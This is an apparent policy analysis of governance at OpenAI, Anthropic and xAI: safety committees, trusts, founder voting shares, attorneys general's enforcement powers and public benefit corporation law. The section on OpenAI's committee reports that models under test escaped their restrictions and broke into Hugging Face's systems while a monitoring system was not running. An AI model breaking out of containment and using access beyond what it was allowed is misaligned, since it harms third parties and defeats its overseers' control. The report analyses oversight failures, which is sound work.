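The foundation had eight directors in October 2025, and seven of them, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception was the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The agreements bar the chair from being a director of the company.

OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to "avoid fragmented governance". This has some merit, because the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 knew too little about how employees and Microsoft would respond, and people who also help run the business would be less likely to misjudge that. But the overlap makes the foundation's power to replace the company's directors nearly useless in a dispute, because most of the directors would have to vote to remove themselves. It also puts the chief executive on the board that oversees the safety committee, though with only one vote.

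The attorneys general required a second foundation-only director within a year. OpenAI first added two people to both boards in July 2026: David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY. Nubank and BNY are both OpenAI customers. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) linked the appointments to a possible stock market listing in 2027.

Paul Christiano then joined the foundation's board and the SSC on 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline. OpenAI had said that one of the foundation's existing directors would switch to serving only on the foundation's board. Because it appointed a newcomer instead, no one had to leave the company's board, and nine of the foundation's eleven directors now sit on both. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the deal's first year, calls this the bare minimum and suggests that the timing had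 more to do with publicity.

Christiano is still an odd choice if OpenAI wants a compliant director. He helped develop the standard method of training models on human feedback while working at OpenAI, which he left in 2021. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of a catastrophic loss of control to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, while stressing that these were subjective estimates. He also said that joining was not an endorsement, and that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Having said this in public, he would find it embarrassing to approve a doubtful release quietly.

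However, he is only one member of the committee. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, lists Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman as members in October 2025, and both also sat on the company's board. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, D'Angelo, Altman and Brockman own shares in Cerebras, a chipmaker with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the restructuring. All three could gain if OpenAI grows fast and buys more chips. That is a reason for them to stay out of some decisions, but it doesn't show that the shares affected any of their votes. D'Angelo was also one of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023.

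OpenAI's board decides for itself whether an outside interest compromises a director's independence. This is awkward because, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a majority of the directors have business ties to OpenAI, including those who run companies that are large customers.

The foundation has a financial interest in OpenAI. By September 2026, its stake was worth nearly $200 billion, so a pause that lowered OpenAI's value by 1% would cost the foundation about $2 billion, twice the minimum it had planned in March to spend over the following year. The foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant could bias the committee towards speed.

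OpenAI presents the foundation's stake in the company as an advantage, because the foundation will have more to give away if the company does well. The money would go to charity, so a director who favoured growth for this reason would not be enriching themselves. But the stake gives every director a respectable argument against delaying a launch, including directors who want the launch for private reasons.

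### What the committee sees

Kolter can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer. He receives whatever the directors receive, and anything else they learn about safety and security. This is better access to information than the directors had in 2023, but if executives give the board an incomplete report, Kolter will receive the same incomplete report.

Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, OpenAI must give the foundation reasonable access to models, research and employees free of charge. If the two disagree about what the foundation reasonably needs, the foundation's board decides. So the safety committee could in principle have its own analysts, paid for by the company, who read raw test results and question the people who ran the tests.

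OpenAI's foundation may have no staff to help it oversee the company. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it employed any, although it had hired several people to run its grants. The foundation also had no chief executive. The safety committee's members are part-time directors, and Kolter and Christiano can hardly check a large developer's test results by themselves.

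Not For Private Gain also cites testimony by Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, in the Musk v. Altman trial. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Taylor replied that the company did the research and "ensures safety", while the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research, so his answer doesn't establish whether the foundation has staff for oversight. Still, "grantmaking organization" is a strange description of a nonprofit whose safety committee can stop a release.

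The committee may get help that OpenAI hasn't announced, perhaps from the company's safety staff or from outside advisers. Company staff would know the models best, but they work for the executives whose decisions the committee reviews, as the old board's informants did in 2023. If the committee lacks staff, the agreement isn't the cause, because it lets the foundation's board request them. However, nine of the foundation's board members also sit on the board that would receive the request.

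### Whether anyone asks the committee in time

The committee seems able to delay releases. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that on many other occasions its requests for more data before a final review had delayed a release. He said that nobody had pushed back.

Kolter's sworn testimony is the best evidence that the committee does something. It describes a review that takes place before the launch, when a delay is still easy to absorb. Requests for data may matter more than the two formal delays, because a company that expects them has a reason to gather the data early. The experiments on process accountability suggest the same.

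It is hard to judge from Kolter's testimony how strong the check is, because he did not name the delayed models or say why or for how long they were delayed. A delay could have been two days for a missing document or two months in which a competitor took OpenAI's customers. Executives may not have pushed back because they respect the committee's authority, or because it has never asked them to give up much.

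On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed an incident that involved decisions made before a release. Models it was testing had escaped their restrictions and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The table shows who knew what beforehand, as Not For Private Gain reconstructs it from the two companies' accounts and press reports.

| Date in 2026 | What people knew or decided |
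|---|---|
| May | A team at OpenAI noticed unusual activity but did not understand what it meant |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test and advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests, three days after a server failure connected with them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face made the breach public, having reported it to law enforcement |
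| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |

The committee does not appear in this sequence of events. It may have known about the earlier warnings and may have approved the decision to resume, but OpenAI has not said so. The company did say that the committee would oversee its investigation. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incident by September, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by the Ukrainian site InternetUA (Syzov, 2026). OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about what Kolter thought of the company's approach to safety.

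Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided the breach. It points to the advice of 27 June and to OpenAI's admission that one of its main monitoring systems "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The coalition doubts that the company was meeting its charter's requirement to consider only the mission.

OpenAI has accepted part of the criticism. In August, it announced new safeguards and said it would slow some training while it revised the Preparedness Framework. It then published a technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which describes gaps in the safeguards on internal tests and sets out plans to improve security and monitoring. Not For Private Gain acknowledges that Anthropic and Meta had similar incidents, but considers OpenAI's probably the most serious.

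The incident is weak evidence that leaders drifted toward self-interest. Technical staff made the known decisions and misjudged a warning, and no public evidence suggests that an executive overruled them for money or status. Honest error fits these facts better, though pressure to test quickly may have contributed. The important warning is also easier to pick out after the breach than it was in June, when the responders presumably had many others to deal with.

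The incident matters more as evidence about oversight. A committee that reviews finished models before launch will miss a danger that arises during testing, unless someone has to report it. OpenAI could fix this with a written rule requiring staff to report any sign that a model has got past its restrictions to the committee, for example within a day, and to get the committee's agreement before restarting the test. The rule would apply even if the responders did not understand what they had found.

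### What the committee can block

The models involved in the breach were not on sale, so the power to halt a release could not have stopped them. The committee also oversees development and can require "mitigation measures", which might let it suspend a test, a training run or the internal use of a model. But the agreements mention halting only releases. The unpublished contract and the resolution of 2024 probably specify whether the committee can halt anything else.

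This uncertainty matters because a leader who wanted the advantages of a powerful model without the committee's scrutiny could keep using it privately without releasing it. If the approval right covers internal use, OpenAI could show this by publishing the relevant paragraph, as Not For Private Gain has asked it to do.

The release of Astra in early September, soon after the breach, seriously tested the committee's authority over releases. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed in its highest danger category for cybersecurity. Syzov reports that the committee has the final say on such releases, so it presumably approved this one. On the day that Not For Private Gain finished its review, OpenAI had still not updated its Preparedness Framework with the safeguards it had promised in advance for models at that level. The committee may have had good reasons to think that Astra's specific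 protections were enough, but outsiders cannot know without seeing those reasons.

The committee has no clear authority over many decisions that affect safety. The mission-only rule doesn't expressly cover lobbying, for example, although a company could increase its profits more by weakening a proposed law than by rushing one model. Not For Private Gain also raises the question of whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The agreements give the committee no stated role in choosing or dismissing the company's head of safety.

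Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares the legal structures of the leading AI companies and concludes that all of them ultimately settle conflicts in favour of financial interest. Kolter's two delays are evidence against the strongest version of that claim, though not very strong evidence, because a delay that nobody resisted may not have involved a conflict. A better test would be a long delay to a profitable model that the chief executive wanted to release, but no such case is public.

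### Who outside can enforce the agreements

The attorneys general can enforce these commitments. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, and the Delaware Department of Justice describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Under California's memorandum, disputes go to a court in San Francisco. The memorandum stays in force unless both sides agree in writing to end it, so a new OpenAI board could not drop the committee on its own.

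Senior people from the company must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the foundation's strategy committee twice a year. The foundation must also give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or any material cut to the Class N rights. Bonta can hire experts at the foundation's expense to review these plans. Material changes to the SSC's authority also require advance notice, but no set number of days.

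The notice rules don't require OpenAI to get Bonta's approval. If he objected to a plan, he would have to persuade OpenAI to change it or go to court before the three weeks ran out. The rules also don't cover a dangerous test or a disputed release. An official might first hear about one at the next quarterly meeting, when the model could already have been on sale for two months.

The attorneys general could also act against foundation directors who neglected their duty, for example by letting the committee approve a dangerous release for commercial reasons. This would be hard to prove without detailed minutes, because the directors would say that they had considered only the mission.

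The agreements require the company to publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates progress toward its mission. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025, so on an ordinary reading the first report was due in October 2026. None appears to have come out by early December 2026. OpenAI might argue that the report isn't late, because the memorandum gives no calendar date.

Not For Private Gain had asked that this first report explain when the committee had used its powers, what staff it had, and how it learned about the security incidents. It also asked for confirmation that the committee's contractual rights would survive a stock market listing. Knowing when the committee had used its powers would by itself make Kolter's testimony much easier to interpret.

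State and federal officials have also started asking questions. On 3 August, the Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) wrote to Altman about the breach. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, reported that Senator Josh Hawley had sent 16 questions and called it reckless to continue testing after staff had detected the behaviour. In October, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

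None of these inquiries relies on the restructuring agreements, and all of them began after the breach became public. California's attorney general has also opened an investigation, and his office can sue OpenAI over the agreements. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California civic groups, has urged him to intervene. His investigators could start by asking for the committee's minutes from May to July, which should show whether anyone told its members about the warnings before Hugging Face did.

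## Anthropic's trust and founder share

Nine of the eleven directors of OpenAI's foundation also sit on the board of the business it oversees. Anthropic's board, by contrast, is separate from the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company and elect most of its directors. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it also gave its co-founders a single share with just over half the votes on most other shareholder matters. Many descriptions of the trust predate the listing, and some of the rules have changed since.

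### Two special shares

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023 and gave it a special class of shares, Class T. These shares let the trustees elect one of the company's five directors at first, then two, and eventually three, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years.

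The company kept that promise early. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) dates the trust's right to elect four of the seven directors to February 2026. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, only three of the trust's four seats were filled on 7 October, because one director had resigned in May and the trustees had not yet replaced him. Ordinary shareholders had elected two of the other directors, chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Investors with preferred shares had elected the last one, Yasmin Razavi.

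The listing changed who fills those last three seats. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, set out five classes of shares:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
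| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes most directors | No |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Since the founders' share carries a majority of that vote, the founders now control all three seats, including the one that investors used to fill. The trust still fills four seats, but one of them has an extra approval requirement.

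### Who chooses the trustees

Under the rules in the November prospectus, as Zinner describes them, the existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. The chief executive has no vote on appointments, so a trustee who opposes a launch apparently needs the other trustees' support, but not the chief executive's, to stay for another year. This is an advantage over OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose members depend on the company's leaders for reappointment.

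The company still has some influence over the choice of trustees. When Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, joined the trust in 2025, Anthropic said that existing trustees chose new ones in consultation with the company. The 2026 rule requires advance notice to the board's Nominating and Governance Committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Notice is weaker than consent, but it lets her object before the trustees decide.

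Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from 27 October, explains that Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of the board. SpaceX, whose controlling shareholder is its founder, uses the same exemption. Anthropic's trust, by contrast, is meant to be independent of management, but the exemption that results from its control allows a member of management to help choose directors.

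Turnover on the trust has been high. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critique from 2024, noted that Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, whom it described as the trust's two experts on AI safety, had left and had not yet been replaced. Christiano had gone to the US government's AI Safety Institute and now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined, but Cuéllar was not among the four trustees Lichtenberg listed in October.

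Those four were Fontaine; Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Bernanke joined in June 2026 and Stubbs in October, so half the trustees had served less than six months when the company listed. The fifth seat was empty. New trustees may be less attached to the founders than the first ones, whom the founders helped choose, but they know less about the company and rely more on what its executives tell them.

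### How the founders vote

The Class F share belongs to a company that the filing calls Founder LLC. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) lists the LLC's members as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Any four of the seven can decide how the LLC votes. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, isn't a member and has no say in its vote.

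If no majority of founders agrees, the Class F share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. Suppose three founders want to keep a director, three want someone else, and one abstains. If 60% of Class A votes go to the new candidate, so do 60% of the Class F votes, and the new candidate wins. Ordinary shareholders can therefore decide an election only when the founders are too divided to decide it themselves.

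This makes founder control at Anthropic different from that at Meta and SpaceX, where one man can outvote everyone else. Dario Amodei needs the support of three other founders, including at least two besides his sister. If his choices became more self-serving over the years, four founders who had known him from the beginning could vote him off the board, but they would need the support of at least one director elected by the trust to dismiss him as chief executive. However, the seven founders have worked together since the company's early days and all gain from its success, so they may come to share the same blind spots.

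According to Lichtenberg, the founders' share lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have been in the LLC for 90 days, so four could leave without ending the arrangement. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the voting rule as a majority of the continuing founders, so if only three were left, any two could control 50.1% of the general vote. A sunset clause of the kind Bebchuk and Kastiel propose would instead let the other shareholders end founder control.

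After the share lapses, the board will split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. KSL notes that companies once favoured staggered boards as a defence against hostile takeovers. A buyer would need more than one annual meeting to replace the directors whom the trust doesn't elect, but so would shareholders with good reason to replace them.

### The founders' voting wedge

Based on figures Lichtenberg reports from the filing, Anthropic's seven co-founders owned roughly 10% of the company. Each owned about 240 million Class A shares, or 1.68 billion among the seven. Anthropic had also put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund, so the company had about 16.9 billion shares in all.

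The listing diluted the founders slightly. Zinner puts the shares sold in November, publicly and privately, at nearly $120 billion, about $2 billion of which went to existing shareholders. At $83 each, the rest comes to around 1.4 billion new shares. If the founders sold none of their own, their stake fell to about 9%.

The Class F share alone gives them 50.1% of the general vote, which makes a wedge of about 41 percentage points. But they can vote their Class A shares as well. If a is the fraction of all Class A shares that the founders own, their combined share of the general vote is:

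V = 50.1% + 49.9% × a

Amazon, Google and the Public Benefit Fund together hold about a third of the company in non-voting Class N shares, so at most about two-thirds of all shares are Class A. The founders' 1.68 billion shares are then about 14% of Class A. If all seven founders vote the same way, they have about 57% of the general vote.

Each founder has also pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. The table shows the case where they have done so and the recipients vote independently.

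| | Before the pledge | After the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' economic stake | 9% | 2% |
| Votes from the Class F share alone | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Wedge from the Class F share alone | 41 points | 48 points |
| Votes including their Class A shares | 57% | 51–52% |
| Wedge including their Class A shares | 48 points | 50 points |

These are estimates because the share counts are rounded. Reuters' *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (2026) cited a report in August that Dario Amodei owned about 2% of the company, more than the 1.3–1.4% these counts imply.

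The pledge would change the founders' wealth far more than their power. At the offer price, each founder's 240 million shares are worth about $20 billion, so a delay that lowered the share price by 1% would cost each of them about $200 million on paper. After the gifts, the same fall would cost each founder $40 million. That is still a lot of money, but the financial motive to rush a launch would be weaker. The pledge would not affect the other two motives for leader drift, status and control.

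With less equity, the founders would gain less from a dangerous launch, so the pledge may make them better at protecting public safety. They would also lose less from a failed project, which may make them worse at protecting shareholders' money.

Founders can also give away shares and still control the votes. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Dario Amodei votes the shares held by two charities. If the founders' gifts came with similar arrangements, the founders' voting power would fall by less than the table suggests.

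### The seat that employees can decide

The trust can fill three board seats freely and the founders can fill three, so the trust's majority depends on the remaining seat, which has the extra approval requirement. If the trust's choice of director for that seat, or its decision to remove that director, is contested, the matter can go to a vote of the employees who hold Class E shares. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the planned employee shares as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

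A successful objection could leave the seventh seat empty and the board split three to three, although the founders couldn't fill the seat themselves because the trust still chooses the director. Under the charter in force before the listing, loops explains, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. If that rule still applies, blocking the seventh director would give Dario Amodei the deciding vote. The filing describes the trust's directors as a majority of the board's *authorized* members, and an empty seat counts towards that majority even though it has no one to vote.

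Employees could side with either the founders or the trust. Many joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety, and staff who had seen a worrying test result might support a trustee who wanted a strict director. On the other hand, the Class E shares have no financial value, but many employees also own shares that do. Anthropic has given its employees a formal vote, so they wouldn't have to threaten to resign as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, but they still have the kind of financial interest that may have influenced that revolt.

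Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, goes further and concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Before the listing, critics worried about other shareholders, and the 2024 critique discussed a rule that let a supermajority of shareholders rewrite the trust's terms. Under a separate charter provision, which loops examined in October 2026, the Class T share could become an ordinary share only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several shareholder classes. If Mowshowitz is right, the people best placed to override the trust are now inside the company.

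There is good reason to have some override, because trustees who choose their own successors and answer to nobody could misuse their position. The owners of Ben & Jerry's have made this complaint about the company's independent board. But a company's leaders are a poor choice to help override a trust meant to restrain them. A court or an outside panel would have less to gain from the outcome.

Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing its Class T share. According to KSL, if someone not committed to the mission obtained it, directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. The company says such provisions preserve flexibility if circumstances change.

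### One contested release

Suppose the ambiguous test concerns cyberattacks instead of biological weapons. According to Sharma, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team checks each model before release for abilities that could help attackers. This time, the results are mixed. Sales staff have promised the model to customers for next week, and some of the red team want another month.

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Dario Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the first decision. Amodei is also a director and one of the seven founders who control the Class F share, so he belongs to two of the bodies that might review that decision.

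The board's safety and risk committee might hear of the disagreement next. In October 2026, its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust had elected both. Narasimhan has experience deciding whether a product with uncertain risks is ready for the public. Sharma says the committee helps oversee safety and security but does not mention a power to halt a release, which OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has.

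The trustees could learn of the problem from those directors or from the company's Risk Report, which they usually receive after executives have approved it. They can only give advice or demand an outside review, unless the report relies so heavily on the danger from competitors' models that it needs the trust's approval. Popular AI notes that the filing denies them any authority over day-to-day management or strategy.

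The trust also has a right to advance notice of certain major actions. According to loops, before the listing these included transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and the notice was meant to let the trust act through its directors to prevent the transfer. An ordinary product launch probably wouldn't count, because the model would stay in Anthropic's hands.

If the executives want to launch, the full board is the most likely body to stop them. With all seven directors present, a delay would take four votes. If both Amodeis and the third founder-elected director favoured the launch, all four of the trust's directors would have to vote for a delay. They would also have to learn about the mixed results in time to call a meeting. A seventh director who owed the seat partly to a compromise with the founders could cast the deciding vote.

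If the model went on sale anyway, the trust could replace the directors it appointed with stricter ones, who could then dismiss Amodei. That would take weeks at least, and, as with the attempt to dismiss Altman, employees and business partners might not accept the result. A milder power would be easier to use. For example, Anthropic could let any two of the trust's appointed directors delay a release for 30 days while an outside expert examined the raw results.

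### Pressure from investors and suppliers

Anthropic mainly argues that the structure protects the company from investors who might demand profits at the expense of safety. In 2023, it said the trustees' independence would let them balance the public's interests with those of shareholders. It now describes the seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Dario Amodei said at the listing that an obsession with safety had been part of the company from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

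The structure does protect the company from outside shareholders' votes. Amazon owns about 14.6% of Anthropic and Google about 13.4%, but neither can vote on general matters, and public shareholders can't replace the board over one quarter's disappointing results. If the founders and the trust both wanted a six-month pause, no group of outside shareholders could vote it down.

Market pressure can also reach Anthropic through its supply and financing contracts. Zinner reports that the company has around $900 billion in long-term commitments, mostly for computing, of which about $70.7 billion falls due within a year of 30 September. Some suppliers are also lenders or shareholders, and their contracts determine when the company can draw on financing. Rijo found that Google could tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. The November share sale turned some of the promised financing into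 cash, which gives the company more room to delay a product. Zinner has no evidence that any supplier has used its contracts to pressure Anthropic, but a chief executive who has to meet a revenue target to get funding has a reason to launch products sooner even if no investor asks for it.

Critics long complained that nobody outside Anthropic could check how the trust worked. As late as 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust's terms as undisclosed. Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its prospectus. That answers much of the complaint, but the company had already asked people to trust the safeguard for more than three years without letting them read its terms.

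The lack of safety expertise is still a fair criticism. The filing says the trust is intended to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The October trustees had plenty of experience in the last three, but none was known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Stubbs, who has advised the government on national security as a member of JASON, a group of scientists, may be well equipped to question how the company interpreted a test. The trustees could also hire specialists. But trustees without their own experts would have to rely on the company's in a dispute over whether seven good results outweigh three bad ones.

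The trust is also not known to have publicly blocked a decision. Executives may have avoided proposals that they expected the trustees to oppose, the trustees may have changed decisions in private, or the trustees may never have seriously disagreed with management. There is at least some sworn testimony that OpenAI's committee delayed models, although it lacks details. Anthropic could provide comparable evidence by publishing how often the trust has asked for an outside review, refused to approve a Risk Report or advised against a release. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who expects the real test to come when serving the public becomes costly.

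### Who can enforce the trust

An earlier analysis, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, predicted that much of the shareholders' power over the trust would depend on who could enforce the trust agreement, which was then secret. Under the published version, the trustees, Anthropic and the holder of the founders' Class F share can enforce it. Other shareholders can do so only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares continuously for a year, and they must keep that stake until the lawsuit ends.

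Based on the share counts above, 10% of the Class A shares would cost around $100 billion at the offer price. Investors can combine their holdings to reach the threshold, but anyone who first bought shares in the listing can't qualify before November 2027. Amazon and Google can't use their large stakes because Class N shares don't vote. Sharma points out that the threshold applies only to enforcing the trust, so smaller shareholders may have other legal remedies.

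Sharma lists no public official among those who can enforce the trust. If the trustees failed to do their job, those with the clearest right to sue would be the trustees themselves, the company and its founders. At OpenAI, by contrast, the attorneys general of California and Delaware can go to court over the commitments that protect its safety committee. Anthropic could sign a similar agreement with a state, or give an outside organisation the right to enforce the trust even if it owns no shares.

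## Public benefit charters, and how xAI dropped one

Anthropic and the business arm of OpenAI are public benefit corporations (PBCs), and xAI used to be one. A PBC names its public benefit in its charter, the founding document it files with a state. Anthropic added a trust and OpenAI added a stricter rule for safety decisions, but the law requires neither.

### What Delaware law requires

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial return, the best interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. After the ambiguous weapons test, a public benefit corporation's directors would have to consider the quarter's shortfall, the possible victims of an attack and the company's stated purpose. Because the subchapter doesn't set weights for these interests, two boards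 could consider all three, reach opposite decisions and both comply.

Directors owe no legal duty to the people the company is supposed to benefit. If a charter promises to benefit humanity, members of the public can't sue the directors for neglecting that promise, and the statute doesn't assign a public official to sue on their behalf. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can sue to enforce the balancing duty. At a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%.

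At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares, so many investment funds could qualify. Enforcing Anthropic's trust requires a stake worth around $100 billion. OpenAI isn't listed, so its shareholders would need the full 2%, which is worth roughly $15 billion judging by the value of its foundation's stake.

Shareholders who qualify then have to overcome a safe harbour, a strong legal protection for directors. A director has met the duty if the decision was informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares doesn't make a director interested unless the same ownership would at an ordinary company. An Anthropic founder with shares worth about $20 billion could therefore count as disinterested when voting on a launch that would raise the share price.

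A public benefit corporation must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress toward them, and it doesn't have to publish the report. A developer that measured public benefit by its number of users could report progress after a reckless launch, as long as the launch attracted more users.

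Shareholders can also vote to end a company's public benefit status. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 341* (2020) lowered the vote needed to adopt or drop the status from two-thirds to a majority. Unless the charter sets a higher threshold, a founder who holds most of the votes and has a willing board could usually drop it even if every other shareholder objected.

### The first court ruling

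Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. No court there directly addressed the duties of a PBC's directors until 29 July 2026, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026). In that case, *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026), the judge, Nathan Cook, dismissed the suit. So as of that decision, Delaware's courts had never made a PBC's directors honour the company's public purpose.

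The company was MPower Financing, which lends to international students. In early 2025 it urgently needed cash, and two investment funds that were already lenders and shareholders offered $20 million. In return, they could convert the debt they already held into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the company's last funding round. This would raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Holders of more than half the shares objected in writing and asked for a vote, but the board didn't hold one. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal.

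Some of the other shareholders sued. When an ordinary Delaware company sells control, its directors must seek the best price for shareholders. Cook concluded that a PBC's directors have no such duty, because they must balance shareholders' interests with the other two. Courts might still examine whether the directors balanced those interests reasonably, but Cook didn't have to settle that question because the safe harbour protected the committee.

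The shareholders had conceded that the committee was disinterested. Their complaint that it hadn't searched hard enough for a better offer concerned only their own money. They later argued that the committee hadn't balanced anything, but offered no supporting facts, and Cook pointed out that they could have demanded the company's records before suing. They also couldn't show that no sensible person would have approved the deal. Cook took that part of the test to require that the company had received essentially nothing for what it gave up, and MPower had received the cash it needed.

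A shareholder who sued over a dangerous AI launch would face the same test. A launch brings in revenue, so a court would be unlikely to find that the company got nothing for it. The shareholder would do better to argue that the directors weren't informed, for example because they never asked about the three failed runs. But the safe harbour is a weak form of process accountability, because directors can normally rely on what executives tell them, and under the standard for ordinary business decisions the shareholder would have to show something close to recklessness.

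### How xAI adopted and dropped its status

xAI was a Nevada company, and Nevada's rules are stricter than Delaware's in several ways. The table compares the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Benefit Corporations* chapter with the Delaware law.

| | Delaware | Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| Vote to adopt or drop the status | Majority, unless the charter requires more | Two-thirds of every class of shares, including non-voting ones |
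| Report on the public benefit | Every two years, to shareholders | Every year, to shareholders and on the company's website |
| Outside standard for the report | Optional | Required, but without an audit |
| Who can sue over the benefit | Holders of 2%, or of $2 million in shares at a listed company if that is less | The company, any director, holders of 2% of a class, and anyone the charter authorises |
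| Duty to the public | None | None |

X.AI Corp. registered as an ordinary for-profit company on 9 March 2023, according to SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a record from Nevada's business portal. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, dates the company's change to a benefit corporation to April 2023. The state's record showed no such change by 14 April, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk-Led xAI Adopts A For-Profit Benefit Corporate Structure* refers to a filing in late November. xAI amended its charter again in May 2024 to end the status, which had lasted about a year at most.

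According to Gizmodo, the purpose stated in xAI's filing was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". This is almost word for word how Nevada law defines the general benefit that every benefit corporation must pursue, and it did not commit xAI to anything specific about AI.

The press covered xAI's adoption of benefit corporation status, but few people noticed for more than a year that xAI had dropped it. In November 2024, xAI joined Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission, and the complaint in *Musk v. Altman* described xAI as "a Nevada benefit corporation". The *Second Amended Complaint, Musk v. Altman* (2025), filed on 22 May 2025, repeated that description, although xAI had given up the status a year earlier.

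xAI's opponents didn't notice either. In its own court filing that April, OpenAI (2025) called xAI a public benefit corporation, and Fortune (2025) did so in May. The Future of Life Institute credits the legal nonprofit LASST, which published its account in August 2025. The lawyers may simply have copied an old description from one complaint to the next, and nothing in the case turned on it. But if OpenAI's lawyers could miss the change in the middle of a lawsuit against xAI, members of the public had little chance of spotting it. A missing annual report on xAI's website might have been a clue, though it could also have meant that the report was late.

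The amendment was valid only if holders of at least two-thirds of every class of shares supported it, so anyone with more than a third of a single class could have blocked it. Their votes aren't public. If xAI followed the law, its investors agreed to give up the public purpose, or at least didn't think it worth defending. The public had no vote and no right to sue, even though the purpose was supposed to benefit society.

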